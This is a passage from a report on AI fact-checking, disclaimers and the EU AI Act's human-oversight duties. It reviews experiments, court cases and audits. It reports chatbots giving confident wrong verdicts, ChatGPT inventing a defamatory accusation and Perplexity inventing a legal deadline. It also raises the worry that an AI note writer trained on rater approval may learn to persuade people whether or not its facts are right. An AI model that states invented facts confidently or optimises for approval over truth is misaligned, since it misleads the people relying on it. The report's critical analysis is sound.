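The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 30 percentage points.

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about 13. The 90% success rate on false headlines does not by itself show that ChatGPT could tell true headlines from false ones, since a program that called everything false would have scored 100%.

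Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's answers than among those who saw only headlines. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise. The optional answers made almost no difference, and neither version improved people's choices about what to share. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing.

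When ChatGPT called a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by 12.8 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, the share rose by 9.1 points. These estimates are rough because the first is based on four headlines and the second on two. ChatGPT correctly called 18 headlines false, but this did not significantly reduce belief in them.

The human fact-checks help explain that last result, since they also barely changed belief in false headlines. They helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines by 15.6 points, and ChatGPT could hardly do the same because it confirmed only three of them.

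The experiment doesn't show that people trust humans more than AI. Participants weren't told who wrote the human fact-checks, which were always right and opened with a clear verdict. An LLM with equally accurate and clear answers might have done just as well. The researchers also added the human fact-check group a year later, at reviewers' request.

### Explanations compared with search results

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with the passages a search engine might return. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia articles and written them to be as misleading as possible. The table shows how often three of the groups judged the claims correctly.

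| Help given | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

ChatGPT's explanations cut the time people took to check claims by more than half without reducing overall accuracy. But when an explanation was wrong, people agreed with it about two-thirds of the time and did worse than people who had no help. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

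ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If people reacted the same way to a better or worse model, explanations would beat passages only when the model was right more than about 70% of the time. At 90%, people would judge about 82% of claims correctly with explanations and 76% with passages. Explanations would therefore be the better choice on average if the model were accurate enough, even if people did just as badly when it was wrong.

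Si and colleagues also tried showing explanations for both sides, and showing the explanation with the passages. Both methods reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone did. Irons and colleagues later found much the same weakness in LLM explanations of science articles.

### What newer models have changed

Accuracy has improved a lot since those experiments, but people still follow wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 US adults discussed political headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headlines were true. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation.

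| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as a right verdict raised it. A chatbot that is right nearly nine times in ten therefore still helps people much more than it harms them. But if people had reacted this way to GPT-3.5, which gave three right and four wrong verdicts on true headlines, they would have ended up trusting true news less.

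These results have two limitations. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The chatbots could also often look up the answer, because the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, which the chatbots had been told to cite where possible.

Much of chatbots' accuracy seems to come from looking up the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Models that reasoned at length did little better than standard ones, and web search helped only moderately, even though the fact-checks were online. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled the average F1 score, but PolitiFact was also the source of the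 correct answers. The test therefore shows that a model can report a fact-check it has been given, but gives little evidence of how well it would judge claims that nobody has checked.

Chatbots can still give wrong answers about a claim after a fact-check is published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about AI-generated images of Earth before and after it published an article debunking them. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models later used Full Fact's work to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly.

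Tests of chatbots on current falsehoods give mixed results. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in a January audit that covered only ten claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well in August on 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show whether chatbots improved between January and August.

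### Asking Grok

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots on X, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a later version of the study that lowers the count to 1.56 million.

That version also compares Grok with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Posts on social media often mix facts, opinions and jokes, and experts can reasonably differ about them. The 57.9% is therefore a poor measure of how often Grok is wrong, but it does show that a single confident verdict is often more certain than the post justifies.

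Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Among the posts for which they recovered an answer, Grok called 40% true and 38% false, and gave a mixed answer or none for the rest. They had Perplexity check a sample of the answers. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. When the two chatbots disagreed, one of them must have been wrong unless the post was ambiguous. Both could also be wrong when they agreed, as with the lawyers who had one AI check another.

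Most worryingly, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Participants in Si and colleagues' study could have done better by reading the passages, but most people who ask Grok get no specific source to check. Court staff who use the Default Assistant, by contrast, see the quoted words next to each recommendation.

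The evidence of political bias is mostly about users. Wack and Warren report that people who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. This doesn't show that either chatbot's verdicts are biased. In an experiment, He and colleagues restricted one chatbot to left-leaning news outlets and another to right-leaning ones, apart from fact-checking sites, and instructed each to reflect that side's views. The right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. When participants could choose, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the chatbot on their own side. People who choose a fact-checker for its politics may therefore get a less accurate one without knowing it.

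The evidence has a bigger gap in its coverage of languages other than English. Renault and colleagues covered only requests in English, but just over half of the requests to Grok in Bobek and colleagues' sample were in other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Bobek and colleagues also cite research showing that LLMs' fact-checking accuracy varies by language.

### How X decides which notes to show

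X also has a slower system, Community Notes, in which volunteers add corrections to posts. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to write notes too, but people still decide which ones appear. A note goes through five steps:

1. A volunteer or an approved AI program writes a short note with links to sources and marks the post as misleading or not misleading.
2. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
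3. An algorithm uses each rater's past ratings to place them on a scale of viewpoints. It doesn't ask about their politics, but in practice the scale closely matches left and right.
4. The algorithm estimates how helpful the note is after allowing for its appeal to one side.
5. If the score is high enough, X shows the note to everyone under the post. This takes at least ten ratings in practice.

The fourth step treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

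rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and the value for a note's helpfulness becomes its score. Suppose that 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning volunteers rate two notes, and 74 of the 100 find each note helpful. For the first note, the 74 are 59 people on the left and 15 on the right, about three-quarters of each group, so it scores well. For the second, they are 72 on the left and only two on the right. The algorithm attributes most of that support to slant and scores the note roughly as if the two groups were the same size. In that case, only half of the volunteers would have found it helpful.

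This rule rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, but they can share a mistake, and a correct note on a divisive subject may never appear. There is some evidence that notes are accurate, though. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That study predates AI writers and covers a subject with plenty of good sources.

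### Are AI notes any good?

The best independent test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI could write only about posts that enough users had already flagged, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. The algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18), but the shares that would have appeared did not differ significantly.

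In Li and Bakker's study, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes appeal to people across the political spectrum, but their figures support this less well for people on the right.

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language than the human notes. Among people who were not fully satisfied with a note, 37% said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. This was often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. X normally doesn't show such a note because it lacks support, but Grok would post the same mistake as an answer.

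Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report much larger numbers for their own AI program, Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. A new AI writer must pass automated tests on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on its ratings. Even so, X showed Community Writer's notes on only about one in ten of the posts the program tried to correct.

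These are the company's own figures, and they measure popularity with raters. The company trained part of Community Writer on what people had found helpful, which could teach it to write notes that persuade people even when the facts are wrong. Miller and colleagues don't report an independent check of whether its notes are true. Community Writer also uses versions of Grok, so Grok and the notes may share mistakes. Human contributors aren't fully independent of Grok either, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited it.

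### Quick answers or checked ones

The argument for chatbot fact-checks is that little else is available. Wack and Warren used a collection of 117,993 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations published over 30 years. X users made more than ten times as many requests to Grok and Perplexity in about seven months. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample had a visible Community Note, and for most of the others, the realistic alternative to Grok was no check.

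Notes also arrive late. In that study, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. AI writers can shorten the wait. When Community Writer and someone else both wrote a note that stayed up, Community Writer was first 60% of the time, but every note still needs ratings before it appears. The delay matters because people repost a misleading post 46% less after a note appears, according to research that Miller and colleagues cite.

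But if one in ten of the 1.56 million answers had been wrong, about the error rate of the better chatbot in He and colleagues' study, about 156,000 answers would have misinformed people in those months. Many of these people would have been wrong anyway. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people would have done better with ChatGPT's explanations than with no help even if ChatGPT had been right only about 35% of the time. But those claims were so hard that people without help did little better than chance. People more often judge ordinary news correctly on their own, so a chatbot has to be much more accurate there to be worth following.

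People are most tempted to use chatbots for breaking news, but chatbots are probably least reliable then because there may be no good source to find. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that the models DeVerna and Yan tested could do worse on breaking news, since most of the claims in the test were older. The problem is likely to be worst in wartime, when the only correct answer in the first hours is often that nobody has confirmed the claim yet. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports far more manipulated content, with far greater reach, in the war that began with the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 than in earlier conflicts.

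X can use both systems together. It already uses questions such as "@grok is this true?" to help decide which posts to send to AI note writers, so a question that gets one person a quick answer can also lead to a checked note that everyone sees. Grok would help more people if it also linked to the passage behind each verdict.

X could also let notes confirm that a post is true. It currently shows only notes that call a post misleading, although Grok judged about half of the questioned posts accurate when it gave a clear verdict. In Wack and Warren's sample, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes supporting posts. Raters marked these helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading, but X displayed none of the supportive notes. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, human fact-checks helped mostly by confirming true headlines.

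## What disclaimers and warnings achieve

Chatbot providers usually include a disclaimer that the output may be wrong or is not professional advice. A disclaimer might lead users to check an answer before acting on it, and it might protect the provider in court. It can do either without the other. A provider might still defeat a lawsuit with a disclaimer that nobody reads, so court decisions are poor evidence of how warnings affect people.

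### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

*One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent reasons for the ruling, two of which involved warnings.

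One reason OpenAI won the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* was that the court found ChatGPT's output did not communicate facts about Walters. In passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Judge Cason held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also stresses Riehl's admission that he did not believe the accusation.

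Walters also lost because he could not show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. Cason answered that his argument would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters had to show "actual malice" as well, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users were evidence against actual malice.

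The remaining reason had nothing to do with warnings. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, Walters was one of its spokesmen, and within 90 minutes Riehl knew that the accusation was false. He also received warnings specific to his request. An article from the think tank AEI quotes Cason's observation that ChatGPT's output included statements that it could not open his link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Specific warnings like these give a reader much better reason to doubt a summary than a general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

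The case therefore leaves open whether a general notice alone would be enough. One of Walters's sponsors, for example, might have asked ChatGPT about him, believed the story and cancelled a contract. The sponsor would have seen the general disclaimer but would have had no failed link or inside knowledge to raise doubts, and Walters would have had a loss to prove. Goldman points out that bringing such claims is pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat them, but he also thinks this lawsuit was too weak to draw many lessons from.

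Walters had argued earlier in the case that warning people a rumour may be untrue does not excuse spreading it if it is false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reproduces part of that argument and notes that Cason let the case proceed without a detailed explanation. Tedone suggests that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people trust AI more. This seems likely, because the later ruling depended on what a reasonable user would believe.

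### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares and was told that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

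In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline lost. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

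Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

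The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. It based the loss on the fare an employee had quoted by telephone, about $380 each way, because Air Canada offered no other figure.

The *Moffatt* decision mentions no disclaimer on Air Canada's chatbot, so it does not prove that disclaimers fail to protect companies, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Air Canada claimed that its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, excluded liability. It never gave the tribunal the text, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether such a term would have worked.

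### Why one company won and the other lost

Cason expected a reasonable user to verify the answer, while the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should. Differences between the cases help reconcile these positions. Air Canada was the authority on its own refund policy, so a customer had good reason to believe its website. OpenAI had no special knowledge of Walters, and Riehl had a link to the complaint he had asked ChatGPT to summarise.

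Negligent misrepresentation compensates someone who relied on a false statement, so Moffatt's decision to buy the tickets helped prove the case. Defamation instead protects the reputation of the person described. Riehl, the only person known to have received the answer about Walters, did not believe it, so it did not harm Walters's reputation with him.

A customer who pays for a citation checker and receives a false "verified" mark is closer to Moffatt than to Riehl, since the company sold the tool as something to rely on. But a lawyer who filed a fake case that the tool had marked as verified would struggle to show reasonable reliance, because courts require lawyers to read what they cite. Someone without legal training might have a better claim, especially if the only warning was in the terms of use.

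Neither decision binds other courts. Tedone thinks a claim like Walters's might also fail in England, though not necessarily because of the warnings. A claimant there has to show serious harm to their reputation.

### Google's AI Overviews in German courts

Two German decisions from 2026 concern answers that anyone using a search engine might see. The Munich Regional Court's judgment, LG München I (2026), involved a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the company's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI-generated summary at the top of the results then linked the publishers to fraud, subscription traps and unanswered calls. The publishers said Google's AI had mixed them up with unrelated companies.

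Google labelled the text as an AI overview and linked parts of it to websites. A three-dot menu gave more information about the source. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google argued users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed and found that the overview was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* also reports that, according to a translation of the judgment, the overviews would lose much of their usefulness if users had to verify every link and statement. This is a serious problem for any audit tool whose provider relies on a disclaimer, because people use these tools to avoid checking everything, and the tool loses much of its value if the provider tells them to check everything anyway.

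The label did not help the publishers either. A quick correction helps someone whom an AI system has wrongly accused more than a warning to readers does. The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

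The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The publishers had asked for an injunction instead of damages, so, unlike Walters, they did not need to prove fault or financial loss. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court treated the overview as Google's own content because the overview used its own words and made claims that appeared in none of its sources, and because victims would otherwise have no remedy. Google said it would appeal.

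Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries. It rejected trademark and unfair competition claims, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm finds this view closer to how AI search works. The two cases involved different claims, so both decisions could stand. But the courts made conflicting assumptions about what ordinary users think they are reading, and an experiment could help show which is right.

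### Terms that exclude liability

A warning that an answer may be wrong is different from a contract term under which the provider won't pay for the consequences. A contract term generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Walters and the German publishers complained about answers given to other people, so a liability limit in those users' contracts could not have taken away Walters's or the publishers' claims.

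Consumer law also restricts what liability a company can exclude, even when the customer has agreed. The EU's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury, or that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the company performs its contract badly. A disclaimer in the terms of service of a contract checker like CLAUDETTE could therefore be unfair.

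Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that provides a paid service cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. What the company tells a customer about the service also becomes part of the contract if the customer takes it into account when deciding to buy, subject to any qualification the company gave on the same occasion.

Under a rule like that, Air Canada would have had a better defence if the chatbot had written "you can apply within 90 days, but our bereavement page has the final rules" than if the airline had put the same warning in a tariff that Moffatt never opened. The qualified answer would also have been more useful to Moffatt.

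These rules protect consumers, so a law firm that buys a citation checker can't rely on them. The firm would have to negotiate better terms or accept the risk.

### What warnings do to users

Experiments can test whether people actually respond to a warning the way judges expect a reasonable reader to. In *“I'm Not Sure, But...”* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

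In the group's 2025 experiment, links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, and inconsistent explanations had a similar effect. An explanation that contradicts itself is an accidental warning about that specific answer, and readers can see it without clicking on anything.

A standard disclaimer is the same for every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested one on 400 people, along with two other ways of discouraging over-reliance. The tasks were logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimates of quantities in images. Participants answered alone, saw an LLM's advice and then answered again. The three measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

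Suppose a tool gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a notice makes people ignore one answer in ten at random. On average, they will avoid two wrong answers but also ignore eight right ones. To do better, a warning has to appear on a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Repeating an instruction to check may not help either, as Skitka found with the "Verify" labels in the flight experiment.

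### Confident errors about Indian law

Expressions of uncertainty can help only if the system is less certain when it is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested this on 60 problems in Indian contract law, using the ordinary consumer versions of three AI systems. Each system had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers removed names and dates so that the systems could not rely on recognising famous cases.

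| System | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 9.1 |

A user who double-checked every answer with a confidence score below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven mistakes, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19. The average scores do not help much in choosing a system either, because Meta AI had a higher average than Perplexity but was less accurate.

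In one problem, a seller broke a contract and the buyer immediately hired someone else to complete it. Indian law requires at least 30 days' written notice before the buyer can recover the cost. Perplexity gave a made-up period of seven days instead. A precise number like this looks as if it was looked up, which probably makes the answer more convincing.

The wording of the prompt may have raised the scores. The researchers told each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict. In at least one problem the law was unsettled, and they expected a reliable system to say so, which is hard to reconcile with asking for a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have influenced confidence. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how these systems would answer an ordinary question, and GPT-5.2 is no longer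 a current model.

They also suggest that the systems gave too much weight to old judgments, because accuracy was lowest on the ten problems about a 2018 reform and related law. But the evidence for this is weak, since each system got only one fewer of those problems right than of the ten about damages and contract terms.

### What the survey of law students can show

The same study surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students about their use of AI, so its percentages may not hold for law students in general. Of these students, 300 said they had come across fake citations from an AI at least occasionally. Those who had seen them several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

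John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after an AI has misled them, but note that the survey cannot establish this. The link could also run the other way, because a student who never looks up citations won't discover that any are fake. The students also reported their own behavior, and the researchers did not observe them checking anything or show them a disclaimer.

The answers suggest that knowing about a risk is not enough. About 82% of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could put them in contempt of court, and about 53% said they checked AI output only sometimes. At least 130 of the 380 therefore knew about the penalty and still checked only sometimes. Some may have been thinking of coursework, where a mistake has less serious consequences. But a notice that AI can invent cases would have told most of these students nothing new. 71% said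 they had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

### Three notices on one flag

If a citation checker flags a case because it can't find it, the provider could put one of three notices next to the flag.

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every flag an audit tool raises, so it doesn't explain why a particular flag might be wrong or how to check it. A user who distrusts the tool may take the disclaimer as permission to ignore the flag, and a user who trusts the tool will probably skip the disclaimer.

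The disclaimer "not legal advice" describes the provider's role. It may help the provider in a dispute over what it promised, and it might prompt someone who can afford a lawyer to consult one. But the user's immediate problem is whether a case cited by the tool exists, which they can often check by looking it up.

The warning "This case is missing from our database, which is incomplete; look it up in the official reports" gives a reason for the flag, another possible explanation and a next step. It resembles ChatGPT's warning to Riehl that it could not open the complaint. Based on experiments with other warnings, it should be the most useful of the three, but none of those experiments compared these wordings.

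The longer notice could also do harm if people stop reading at "incomplete". Suppose a set of filings contains 1,000 citations, 20 of them to invented cases, and the database lacks 10% of the real ones. The tool will fail to find 98 real cases and 20 fake ones. A user who blames every missing case on gaps in the database will be right about five times in six, and will file all 20 fakes. If a quarter of the citations were invented, as in drafts by the oldest ChatGPT model in the Princeton study, more than three-quarters of the missing cases would be fake. The notice should therefore tell users not to cite a missing case in a filing until they have found it.

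Telling users to look up a case is also poor advice for those who can't. A self-represented litigant may not know what the official reports are, and the case may be available only in a commercial database. The notice could give the volume and page and say that a public law library may have free access. If the tool has a link to a free copy, the notice should include it.

Warnings may be even more useful on items the tool has not flagged, because people tend to stop checking there. A green tick could carry the words "This case exists. We have not checked your quotation or what the court decided." This would tell users what they still need to check, but the experiments above don't show whether they would do it.

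A provider could test the effect of different notices at low cost. It could give volunteers a brief containing fake cases, real cases missing from the database and real cases with false quotations, and show each person one of the notices or none. It should count how many false citations they leave in, how many valid ones they delete and how often they open a source. If 60% of people shown one notice looked up the case, compared with 75% of those shown another, about 150 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

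## The European duty of human oversight

For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires more than a warning that users can ignore. The company that develops such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it, and an organisation that uses it (the deployer) must assign suitable people to do so. Most audit tools for lawyers and consumers are not high-risk under the Act, but a tool like the Default Assistant probably would be if a European court used it.

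### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
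- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A clerk can easily stop a tool that reviews debt cases by closing the program, and can then read the file. Monitoring the tool for faults is much harder, because someone has to reread a sample of the cases it passed, and Article 14 doesn't mention sampling.

The clause on automation bias is also weaker than it appears, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the problem. In Skitka's flight experiment, explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced only one kind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the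 bias. For example, a provider can tell a court to check every recommendation, but the court decides how much time its staff have for each case.

Article 26 sets out some of the deployer's oversight duties. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises the main one as choosing overseers with competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers have the necessary support. This arguably includes time to read the file, but the Act sets no minimum time.

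The strictest rule in Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This two-person rule does not apply to courts that use AI to review cases.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

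One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards detailing how providers can comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards.

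If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by 2 August 2030 according to the European Commission. A court that installed a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before the duties applied, unless an upgrade, perhaps to a newer language model, counted as a significant change.

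Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty already applies to tools of every risk class, so a European law firm that uses a citation checker has to take steps to train its staff now, even though the checker is not high-risk.

### How the Act decides what is high-risk

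Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a), which Springlex reproduces, covers systems meant to help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, where a body other than a court settles the dispute.

Even if a system is on the list, it can escape the high-risk class under the European Commission's *Article 6* if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. At least one of these conditions must hold:

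- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing a file.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable someone is. The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

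The European Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines on these rules. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) date from 19 May, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*, and no final version appears to have followed. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively, but regulators will probably follow them.

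Under the draft, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to review its output. The rule is sensible because a provider could otherwise avoid the duty to make human review effective by promising that some review would happen.

### A court's default-judgment assistant

The Default Assistant tells court staff in Los Angeles whether a debt case meets each legal requirement. In doing so, it applies the law to the facts, and the draft covers help with individual elements of a case as well as with the whole. The Commission also treats help with either interpretation or application as enough, although the Act joins the two with "and".

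No exception to the high-risk classification seems to apply to the Default Assistant. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples, classes software that drafts small-claims decisions or orders for payment as high-risk, with no exception. The Default Assistant does not draft decisions, but under the guidelines a tool that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than preparatory work.

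Removing the recommendations might take the tool out of the high-risk class. The Commission excludes software that searches the evidence and refers staff to relevant content, as long as it does not analyse or evaluate what it finds. This less regulated design could also be better, since an LLM's explanations made people worse at detecting errors in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. But staff could still miss a page that the search failed to find, and Article 14 would not require anyone to guard against this.

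Another option is to run the tool after a person has decided. In one of the Commission's examples, a judge drafts a decision and software then compares the draft with the file to find factual questions it does not address. The software is exempt if it does not suggest how to answer them. Some research also supports this order, as people relied less on an AI when they had to decide first.

The draft guidelines, however, give software that flags errors in finished work as an example of an exempt system, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Suppose a clerk approves a judgment and the tool then flags that the plaintiff has requested €500 more than it claimed. Correcting this changes what the debtor owes. If that removes the exemption, the exemption would cover only tools whose flags make no difference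 to the parties.

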